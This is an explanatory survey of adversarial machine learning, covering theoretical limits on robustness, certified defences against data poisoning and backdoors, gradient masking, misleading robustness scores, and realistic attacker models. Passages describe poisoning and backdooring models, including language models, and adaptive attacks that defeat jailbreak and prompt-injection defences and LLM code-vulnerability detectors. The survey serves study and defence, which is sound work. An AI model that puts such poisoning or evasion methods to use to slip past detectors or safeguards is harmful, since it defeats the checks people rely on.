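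Later work disputes what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things that people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, since a truly useful feature should also help in other kinds of learning. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks don't use these features. It calls such attacks adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that non-robust features exist, but it can't show what share of attacks depend on them.

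### Is there a limit for every classifier?

Some theorems about evasion apply to every classifier, whatever its weights or training data, because they depend only on how the inputs are distributed. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies close to any set that contains at least half of it. The concentration function $\alpha(b)$ is the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than $b$ from such a set.

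*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) applies this to the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If the classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, then more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of a mistake. Otherwise, at least half of all inputs would be farther than $b_1$ from every mistake, and all but a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of inputs would lie within $b_1$ of that half. Since mistakes make up more than $\alpha(b_1)$ of inputs, at least one mistake would lie within $b_1$ of that half, which is a contradiction. Because more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of a mistake, allowing a further change of $b_2$ means that all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ lie within $b_1 + b_2$ of one.

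If an input has $n$ independent features and the attacker pays for each one changed, a known inequality gives numbers. For any set $S$ with probability $P(S)$, the share of inputs within $b$ changes of it is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{P(S)}$$

If a classifier uses 10,000 features and has an error rate of 1%, changing 304 features, or about 3% of them, is enough to make it misclassify 99% of inputs. With a million features, it takes 3,035 changes, or 0.3% of the features.

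This argument needs a classifier that makes some mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result that covers perfect classifiers too, for inputs in a cube where every feature lies between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, relative to an even spread over the cube, and suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give after correcting a typo, a Euclidean change of $\epsilon$ defeats the classifier on at least a share

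$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

of the class. If the class is spread evenly, so that $U = 1$, a change of length 1 defeats the classifier on 99.3% of inputs. In a cube with 10,000 dimensions, opposite corners are 100 apart.

Real images are not spread like this, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related and nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like static. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class in three image collections. For 32 × 32 pictures of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about $e^{-0.8n}$ with $n = 3{,}072$, which makes $U$ at least $e^{2458}$. The formula then gives no guarantee for changes shorter than about 28, but two random points in the cube are only about 23 apart. The boxes shrank even faster at higher resolutions. The estimated volumes may be too small, because the largest images had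 27,648 dimensions and some classes had only about 30,000 samples, most of them altered copies. But they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to apply.

A class can still be vulnerable when the theorem doesn't apply to it. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class fits almost entirely into a very small volume. This condition isn't sufficient, because the classes also have to be far enough apart. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) directly estimated how much error under attack concentration makes unavoidable on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In most settings, the best robust models of the time made far more errors than that, so concentration did not explain most of their vulnerability.

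For the poisoning version of the argument, Mahloujifar and colleagues treat the whole training set as a single point in a space with one dimension per example. The dimensions are independent if the examples are drawn independently, which is a standard assumption about training data and much closer to the truth than the assumption that pixels are independent. The set $S$ now contains every training set from which the learner would produce a classifier that mislabels a chosen input.

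The same inequality then gives the same numbers. If 1% of clean training sets of 10,000 examples lead to that mistake, an attacker can cause it for 99% of training sets by replacing at most 304 examples with correctly labelled ones. This number grows with the square root of the training set's size, so the attacker needs to replace a smaller share of a larger set. However, the attacker has to see the entire training set before choosing what to replace, and the proof shows that suitable replacements exist but doesn't give a fast way to find them.

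The result also depends on how often the learner fails on clean data. A failure probability of one in a million raises the number only from 304 to 430, but an astronomically small one raises it much further. Partition-and-vote defences can reach such small probabilities because, if each separately trained classifier is usually right about an input, the chance that a majority of them is wrong falls exponentially with the number of classifiers. Such a defence can therefore tolerate poisoned examples in proportion to the size of the training set, as the lethal dose conjecture requires, without contradicting the theorem.

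## What can be guaranteed instead of estimated?

To guarantee that no attack within the budget can do more damage than the known ones, we need a proof that covers every such attack. This is hard for neural networks because nobody can trace how each possible change to the training data would alter millions of weights. Partition-and-vote defences avoid the problem by changing the learner so that the proof only requires counting.

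### Counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ parts and trains a separate base classifier on each. The base classifiers vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, assigns each example to a part. For images, this number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by $k$. An example's part depends only on the example itself, so inserting or removing one example affects one part, one base classifier and at most one vote.

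Suppose 50 base classifiers vote on a photograph, with 35 votes for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 5 for other labels. The most that one insertion or removal can do is turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which narrows the gap of 25 by 2. After 12 such changes "cat" still wins by 23 to 22, but a 13th could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and its strongest rival has $n_2$, the prediction survives

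$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the example from one part and may add the new version to another. The certificate of 12 therefore covers six altered examples.

The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the data or the design of the base classifiers. It does require that the same part always produce the same classifier, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seeds. The training set doesn't have to be clean. If an attacker has already made 12 changes, the clean training set is within 12 changes of the one the owner received, so training on it would have given the same answer.

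Each certificate applies to one chosen input and holds even if the attacker uses the whole budget on that input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses* extends this guarantee to backdoors.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) sets out the extension, which holds as long as the trigger cannot fool the classifier without poisoned training data. A photograph with a trigger is another input, and the gap between its own votes determines how many poisoned examples it would take to change its label.

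### The price of more votes

With $k$ base classifiers, no certificate can exceed $k/2$ changes. Large certificates therefore need many parts, so each base classifier has little data to learn from. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last column gives the largest number of changes at which Levine and Feizi could still certify half of the test images as correctly labelled.

| Data set | Parts | One base classifier | The vote | Changes survived |
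|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |

MNIST digits are so easy that a base classifier gets half of them right after training on about 20 images. On CIFAR-10, even 1,000 photographs per base classifier are too few for good accuracy, and the best certificate covers nine changes to a training set of 50,000. The lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues implies that no other defence could do much better with the same data if the base classifiers come from the most data-efficient learner.

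Certificates can be much larger against a weaker attacker. If the attacker can flip labels but not change the images, every base classifier can learn general visual features from all the images and needs only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this method reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and half of the test images had certificates covering 392 flipped labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets larger certificates by reusing each example. It splits the data into $kd$ parts and gives each part to $d$ of $kd$ base classifiers, so every classifier still trains on a $1/k$ share of the data. Suppose a poisoned example reaches four classifiers, of which two vote "cat", one "dog" and one "horse". An attacker who wants "dog" to win can cut cat's lead over dog by 2 for each cat vote changed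 to "dog" and by 1 for the horse vote, while the dog vote offers no gain. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 5, whereas the simpler method has to assume a loss of 2 for every vote, or 8 in total.

On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, this raised the share of images certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, but required training 1,600 networks instead of 50.

These percentages assume that the attacker can use the full budget against each test image separately. An attacker trying to lower overall accuracy has to divide that budget among the images. If the attacker can change the correct prediction for either of two images but not both, neither image has a certificate, yet accuracy on the pair cannot fall below 50%. Wang and colleagues found only a small difference for a single change to the CIFAR-10 training set. With 50 parts and no reuse, they could certify 67.9% of test images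 individually and an overall accuracy of 68.8%.

### A limit on the overall error

An owner who cares only about overall error can use a different kind of proof. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies learners that discard outliers and then train on what remains. The filter removes any example that is too far from the centre of its class, or too far along the line that joins the two class centres. The attacker can add poisoned points numbering up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean data, but only those in $C$, the set of points that pass the filter, have any effect.

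For any weights $w$, define

$$U(w) = L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in C} \ell(w; x, y)$$

which is the average loss on clean data plus the most that the poison could add. By the same argument as for the bound that Suya and colleagues computed from the constraint size, the learner's loss on clean data is at most $U(w)$ for every $w$, whatever the poison. Their bound is a looser version of $U$ for one particular choice, the weights learned from clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the weights that make $U$ smallest.

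In the spam filter with a clean loss of 0.05 and a constraint size of 25, a 3% budget gave a bound of 0.83. Suppose that halving the weights and the threshold raises the clean loss to 0.15. The largest possible loss on a poisoned message falls from 26 to 13.5, and the bound falls to $0.15 + 0.03 \times 13.5 = 0.56$.

The search also produces an attack. At each step, the algorithm finds the point in $C$ with the highest loss under the current weights, adds it to the poison, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the loss is convex, the total loss this attack causes approaches the upper bound as the number of poisoned points grows.

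For the bound to apply approximately to error on fresh data, the average loss on clean training data must be close to the loss on fresh data, and the filter must not discard many clean examples that matter. The calculation also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage rather than as a guarantee for a deployed system.

They tested it on SVMs that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, which makes it possible to compare proved and measured limits on one task:

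| Learner | Poison | Highest error from an attack | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the true class centres | 30% | 4% | 7% |
| No filter (Suya and colleagues) | 3% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

With the filter, the worst case lies in an interval 3 points wide. Without it, the interval is 16.5 points wide, even though the attacker has a tenth as much poison. The filter excludes the extreme data points that an upper bound must otherwise allow for.

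The 7% bound, however, applies to a filter that uses the true class centres, which are unknown in practice. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them and then place poison far outside the original limits. At 30% poison, the error rate reached 40%. Even the ideal filter gave little protection to a film-review classifier with nearly 90,000 word features, where 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%.

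### Certifying ordinary training

Most models are trained in the ordinary way, without voting or a filter. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write poisoning, training and prediction as one optimisation problem. Its variables include the altered data, the weights after every training step, the predictions on test inputs, and a 0 or 1 for each training example to mark whether the attacker changes it. Equations link these variables exactly as training does, and a solver looks for the changes that cause the most test errors.

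The solver tracks the most damaging attack it has found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack can do. When that attack's damage equals the limit, the owner knows the exact worst case and has an attack that causes it.

Earlier methods for ordinary training calculate a range of possible values for each weight and update the ranges at every step. This loses information about how the values are related. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives a range from −1 to 1. The excess accumulates during training, and in these experiments the earlier methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

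The exact method works only for tiny problems so far. Sosnin and colleagues used models with a single linear layer and training sets of 80, 100 and 320 examples. On the set of 100, the solver could prove the exact worst case within the one-hour time limit only for five or fewer flipped labels. With more flips, it still produced a valid bound on the worst case, but not the exact value. The guarantee also holds only for one set of starting weights and one ordering of the data, so training again with a different random seed requires a new proof.

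### Guarantees for generated text

A language model chooses one token after another, and each choice affects the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish two guarantees for such models. Stability means poisoning within the budget cannot change any token of an answer. Validity means such poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output, though it may otherwise change the wording.

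Validity is often much easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word, with 12 votes for "add", 8 for "pour" and none for the harmful word "ignite". Changing two votes could produce a tie between "add" and "pour", so stability is guaranteed against only one change. For "ignite" to tie for the lead, the attacker must change seven votes, for example five from "add" and two from "pour", which leaves 7, 6 and 7. Validity is therefore guaranteed against six changes.

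Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on models that choose which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model with about a billion parameters on each part. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The median certificate covered 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, which is close to the maximum possible with 500 votes. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, because the 500 models had to run in turn. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

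The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. If an attacker had already poisoned the original model, all 500 copies would be poisoned too, so the certificate offers no protection against the 250 pretraining documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker found stability hard to guarantee beyond a few words. They split data on human preferences between answers into 20 parts. With plain vote counting, they could certify an average of about six tokens per answer against one change, and less than one against nine.

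Actual attacks did much less damage than these certificates allow for. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to insert references to Tesla into answers, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model and at most 5.7% on the ensemble of the same type. No certificate applies at that level of poisoning, since every part contains poisoned examples. The proof has to assume that one bad example completely controls a model's vote, but this attack usually failed to win the vote even with a tenth of the data poisoned.

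### Adding noise to the input

Voting can also protect against evasion, with noisy copies of the input taking the place of parts of the training set. In randomised smoothing, the owner adds random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, runs many noisy copies through a base classifier and returns the most common label. Suppose the most likely label has probability $p_A$ and the next most likely has $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with a Euclidean length below

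$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The proof is based on the most fragile base classifier that fits these probabilities. An attacker who changes the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. This does the most harm if all the wrong answers lie directly ahead, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. If 10% of the copies fall beyond that boundary, it is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre of the cloud. Moving the cloud by 0.3 reduces the share of right answers from 90% to 75%, and moving it by 0.64 reduces it to 50%. Any other base classifier with the same probabilities does at least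 as well.

No proof can give a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the base classifier might be one for which the guarantee fails just beyond this radius. If the base classifier is linear, the radius equals the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

### Why the guarantee is probabilistic

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the owner estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. An unlucky sample can make the radius too large. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and a cautious estimate of $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. An owner who issues a million certificates this way should expect up to 1,000 to be wrong. Partition-and-vote has no such error, because the owner counts every vote.

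The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. If 100 out of 100 copies get the same label, the cautious estimate of $p_A$ is only 0.933, and with noise of 0.5 the radius is 0.75. If 100,000 out of 100,000 agree, the radius rises only to about 1.9, even if the base classifier would give that label to every possible input.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results by training each base classifier on noisy images and choosing the best of several noise levels for each radius:

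| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but hides detail that the classifier needs. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds. But an attacker can move an input to a point where the top two labels are almost equally likely, and the prediction procedure then often declines to answer.

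### Noise against backdoors

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test input. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) apply smoothing to both at once. They train thousands of models, each on a random sample of the training set with noise added to the examples, and add noise to the test input before the models vote.

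An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Total variation distance, used earlier in the argument for the lethal dose conjecture, is one example. If clean and poisoned data lead to similar distributions of noisy samples, each label's expected share of the vote must also be similar, because it cannot change by more than the total variation distance between those distributions.

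Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of 10,000 training examples, and each model trains on 50 examples drawn at random with replacement. A sample has a $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.605, chance of containing no altered example, so the poison can affect at most 39.5% of the models. If 90% of the models would predict a label when trained on clean data, at least 50.5% still predict it after the poisoning, and it keeps its majority.

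Noise helps further if the attacker can change each example only slightly. With a maximum Euclidean change of 1 and noise of 1, the total variation distance between a sample containing one altered example and its clean version is only 0.38, rather than 1. Averaged over the possible numbers of altered examples in a sample, the largest shift in the vote falls from 39.5 to about 16.5 percentage points. If the attacker can also add a trigger of length 1 to the test input, the largest shift rises to about 45 points, because the trigger reaches every model, including those trained on clean samples, and the winning label then needs about 95% of the vote.

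Rose and Oprea's framework combines such limits for different kinds of noise and attacker, and can use other divergences that give tighter results. In their test on handwritten 1s and 7s, the attacker could alter 2% of the training examples and add a trigger, each with a maximum Euclidean length of 1. The method certified over 45% of test images as correct. An earlier method that added noise without sampling fell to a trivial level once more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned.

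This took 10,000 trained models, and the guarantee is still modest. A classifier that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and no poison or trigger could change its answers. The benefit of noise also shrinks quickly as the permitted changes grow. On the full set of ten digits, in tests without a trigger, noise gave much larger certificates than sampling alone for changes of length 1, but almost no advantage at length 2.

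### Does a certificate make a model secure?

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same label, but not that the label is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75 can certify all its answers, including the wrong ones. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, so a certificate does not prove that an input is genuine.

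Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who can see the certified radius knows that no smaller change will succeed, and can start searching beyond it. They therefore want owners to show certificates only to people they trust. Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent and turn certification into "security theater".

A certificate cannot detect an attack, as the critique says, but it can limit what an attack has achieved. Suppose an input arrives with a certified radius of 0.64, which means that every input within 0.64 of it gets the same label. If an attacker moved it by less than that, the original input would have received the same label, so the attack did not change the label. Only a move of at least 0.64 could have changed it. The label may still be wrong, but if the move was smaller than 0.64, the classifier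 would have made the same mistake without the attacker. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so a classifier does not score higher for being consistently wrong.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the label does not change if the attacker stays within the certified limit. They also accept that some would call partial protection better than none, but argue that overconfidence could cancel the benefit. The paper does not test this prediction about how people will behave.

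Their objection about the choice of norm is harder to answer, because real attackers do not have to stay within the limit in the proof. A Euclidean certificate doesn't cover a rotated image if the rotation changes the pixels by more than the radius. It also gives little guarantee against small changes to every pixel. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers a change of only $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0013$ to all of them at once, or about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The usual ImageNet benchmark allows the attacker four levels.

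## When does a security measurement mislead?

Useful certificates are unavailable for most modern classifiers, so most published security figures come from running attacks, and a few come from formulas meant to predict what an attack would achieve. Both can greatly overstate security, because the attack may search poorly or the formula may measure something other than vulnerability. Even a well-made measurement can mislead if it assumes the wrong attacker or reports an average that hides the worst failures.

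### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the loss. Such an attack can fail even when a small change to the input would fool the classifier, because the gradient is zero or random, or points the wrong way. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who searches differently can still find the inputs that fool the classifier.

Rounding error alone can mask a gradient. Suppose a logistic classifier gets an input right with a margin of 5. Multiplying its weights and threshold by 4 raises the margin to 20 without changing any label or minimal cost. The classifier's confidence in the right answer is now $1 - 2\times10^{-9}$, which rounds to exactly 1 in arithmetic that keeps about seven digits. The gradient is proportional to one minus the confidence, so if the program uses the rounded number, the gradient is exactly 0 and the attack leaves the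 input unchanged.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that two neural networks for reading marks on ballots gave attackers zero gradients because of numerical instability in models that were often completely confident. On another network, the attack's success did not rise steadily with its budget. A modified loss function overcame the problem.

Defences can also mask gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences that round the input or apply another step-like function to it, which leaves no usable gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs between runs, or pass the input through such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. All of these have workarounds. For instance, if rounding barely changes an image, the attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding.

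### Defences that failed a second test

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers had claimed, without proof, that all nine could resist an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of four to 0%. Adversarial training did not mask gradients, and a network trained that way still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

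The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, but trying to build one doesn't guarantee that it will be good. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 13 broken defences mentioned earlier came from papers that had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy defeated all 13, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

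That conclusion now looks too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) searched for attacks automatically and found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful inputs than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues used a language-model agent to attack defences. It broke 75% of those written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. The 13% figure is probably out of date, because language models have improved a great deal since that test in March 2025.

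The same mistake has recurred with newer systems. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content it should refuse, and others to stop prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same problem in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training images. Simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more of the private data, so the defences had seemed private partly because the earlier attacks searched poorly.

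Some defences do survive adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One failed, but another, which produced more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. It too showed signs of masking when the attacker could make larger changes.

### How to tell that a search has failed

A failed search often gives results that are logically impossible for a good one. Athalye and colleagues list several such signs, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned them into a longer checklist. The main checks are these:

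| What a sound attack should show | Why |
|---|---|
| Success never falls as the budget grows | A larger budget permits everything a smaller one does |
| Success reaches 100% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could swap in an input from another class |
| Many small steps work better than one large step | The attack can correct its direction as it goes |
| Knowing the weights helps | An informed attacker could always ignore them |
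| Random sampling finds nothing the attack missed | Following a useful gradient is much more efficient |
| Doubling the number of steps changes little | Otherwise the search stopped too early |

Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 30% of images at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and on 25% at 8/255. The changes that worked at 4/255 are still allowed at 8/255, so the true success rate there is at least 30%. The drop shows that the attack is faulty, so its other results are suspect too.

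For some attack budgets, the highest accuracy a classifier can achieve is known in advance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on that image, so reported accuracy above chance means that the attack failed.

Poisoning attacks can fail the first check as well, as several of Suya and colleagues' attacks did on the Enron spam data.

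Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence could pass every check and still be useless, and that some of the strongest defences do not pass them all. The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) found that no unified procedure yet detects masking in every kind of system.

### A robustness score that needs no attack

If attacks can fail, it is tempting to measure robustness without one. The best-known attempt is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It estimates a distance within which no change can alter the label. Let $f_c(x)$ be the network's score for the class it predicts and $f_j(x)$ its score for another class $j$. If $L_j$ is the steepest slope of $f_c - f_j$ anywhere near the input, measured in the dual norm, then no change shorter than

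$$\min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can alter the label, as long as it stays within the region where $L_j$ applies. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere and this is the cost formula from earlier.

CLEVER samples the slope near an image because nobody can check it at every point. In the original experiments, the program drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and kept the steepest slope in each batch. It then fitted a distribution to those 500 maxima and used the distribution's upper limit as $L_j$.

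Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and that masked gradients can make the estimate far too high. For example, suppose a classifier has one feature and a score gap of $4x - 2$. At $x = 1$ the gap is 2 and the slope is 4, so dividing the gap by the slope correctly gives a distance of 0.5. If the classifier instead rounds $x$ to the nearest 1/255 before scoring it, an attacker still needs a change of about 0.5, but the score now changes in steps. Its slope is therefore 0 at practically every sampled point, and CLEVER returns its maximum value, which Weng and colleagues had set at 5.

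The theory behind CLEVER does not cover functions that jump. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which satisfies the theory but is almost impossible to find by sampling. If ramps cover one ten-millionth of the range, 512,000 samples have about a 5% chance of landing on one. On a real computer, rounding can also create unintended jumps, and the score comes with no warning when this happens.

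Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is a tool for designers, who know what their network does to its input and can therefore use Athalye and colleagues' workaround, computing the slope as though the rounding were absent. CLEVER also uses the network's raw scores, which avoids confidences that round to 1. Weng and colleagues tested the method on an ImageNet network with two kinds of input processing that mask gradients, and neither inflated the score. For randomly chosen wrong labels, the average score was 0.356 without processing, 0.262 when the image was reduced to fewer brightness levels, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

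The reply works for masking that the designer knows about, which Goodfellow had already conceded might be manageable, but not for accidental masking. It also doesn't answer the other half of the objection, that a sampled slope can be too low even without masking. For up to 25% of images in the original experiments on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, the CLEVER score exceeded the size of a change that had fooled the network, so the supposed safe distance was wrong, though usually by a small amount.

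### The same name for a different quantity

A familiar name does not guarantee that a score measures the same thing. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report CLEVER scores for each type of network attack. Their formula is

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2$$

with $N = 100$ samples from one class. This is the average distance between two samples of that class. It contains no scores, no slopes and no classifier, so it would be the same for a perfect detector and for one that guessed at random.

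The measure averages distances between samples, so a low value doesn't show that a class lies close to the decision boundary, although Raj and colleagues interpret it that way. If a class has samples at 0 and 10 and the boundary is at 0.05, the average distance between samples is 10, but a change of 0.05 is enough to get the first sample past the detector. The paper's scores, below 1.5 for reconnaissance attacks and above 8 for password-guessing attacks, therefore describe how spread out the traffic is. A second measure in the paper, "perturbability", averages the same distances over all the test samples of a class, so its agreement with the first doesn't confirm the interpretation.

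Replacing the classifier exposes this error, because a measure of a classifier's robustness has to change when the classifier does. Raj and colleagues also ran real attacks on their detectors, and this objection doesn't affect those results.

### Attackers who ignore the norm

A norm limits changes to an image so that its correct label stays the same. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every colour value has moved by 3%. Malware authors instead need the program to keep working, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, the change does not have to be small. A malware author can add a megabyte of unused data to a file, a fraudster can split one payment into ten, and a spammer can rewrite the whole message as long as it still advertises the product. These changes are all very large in any of the usual norms.

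The norm can also allow changes that could not occur in real data. Suppose the record of a network connection lists 10 packets, an average packet length of 100 bytes and a total of 1,000 bytes. An attack might change only the total, lowering it to 950, but no real connection could produce that record. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their altered records may not correspond to possible traffic.

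Building the real object and testing whether it still does its job can show whether an evasion is valid. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) studied language models that scan code for security flaws. Instead of using a norm, they required the edited code to remain valid and still contain the flaw. When they compiled a subset of the edited programs, about 9% of the edits of one kind broke the code. Without that test, those edits could have counted as successful evasions.

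Real attackers' methods are less well documented. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that outsiders normally can't see an intrusion detector's weights or send it test queries, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), real attackers have to get past a whole system instead of a single model, and don't need to make their changes imperceptible.

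This evidence is incomplete because the attackers who succeed are the hardest to observe. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that defenders struggle to tell an attack from an unfamiliar but genuine input. Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search, choosing candidate changes at random and keeping the best.

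Norm-bounded tests are still useful because they are precise enough for two laboratories to compare results, and because they involve a deliberate search for the worst case. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly. Carlini and colleagues accept that a system that passes a norm-bounded test may not be robust to realistic attacks, but consider it almost certain that a system that fails one is not. The second claim is reasonable for images, where nearly every small change gives another possible image. It is much less certain for network traffic, where a detector might fail only on records that cannot occur.

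### Averages that hide the worst case

A measurement that uses a strong attack and a realistic attacker model can still mislead if it summarizes the results with the wrong statistic. In targeted poisoning, for instance, an average success rate hides large differences between targets. Averaging over attacks can also mislead, because a real attacker can try several and needs only one to succeed.

Sun and colleagues count a detection as robust only if the detector still finds the flaw after all five kinds of edit they tried. They use the term "complete resistance" for the share of detections that meet this standard. The detector CodeAstra found 3,454 of 5,000 flaws in unedited code, but only 4 of those detections (0.12%) withstood every edit. StarCoder2-15B found 99% of the flaws in unedited code but kept fewer than 10% of those detections. GPT-5-mini kept 56%, but the edits used against it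 had been designed for another model, so a direct attack might lower that share.

Sun and colleagues describe complete resistance as a lower bound on security under the attacks they tested. But it is an upper bound on security against every possible edit, because adding a sixth kind of edit can lower it but not raise it.

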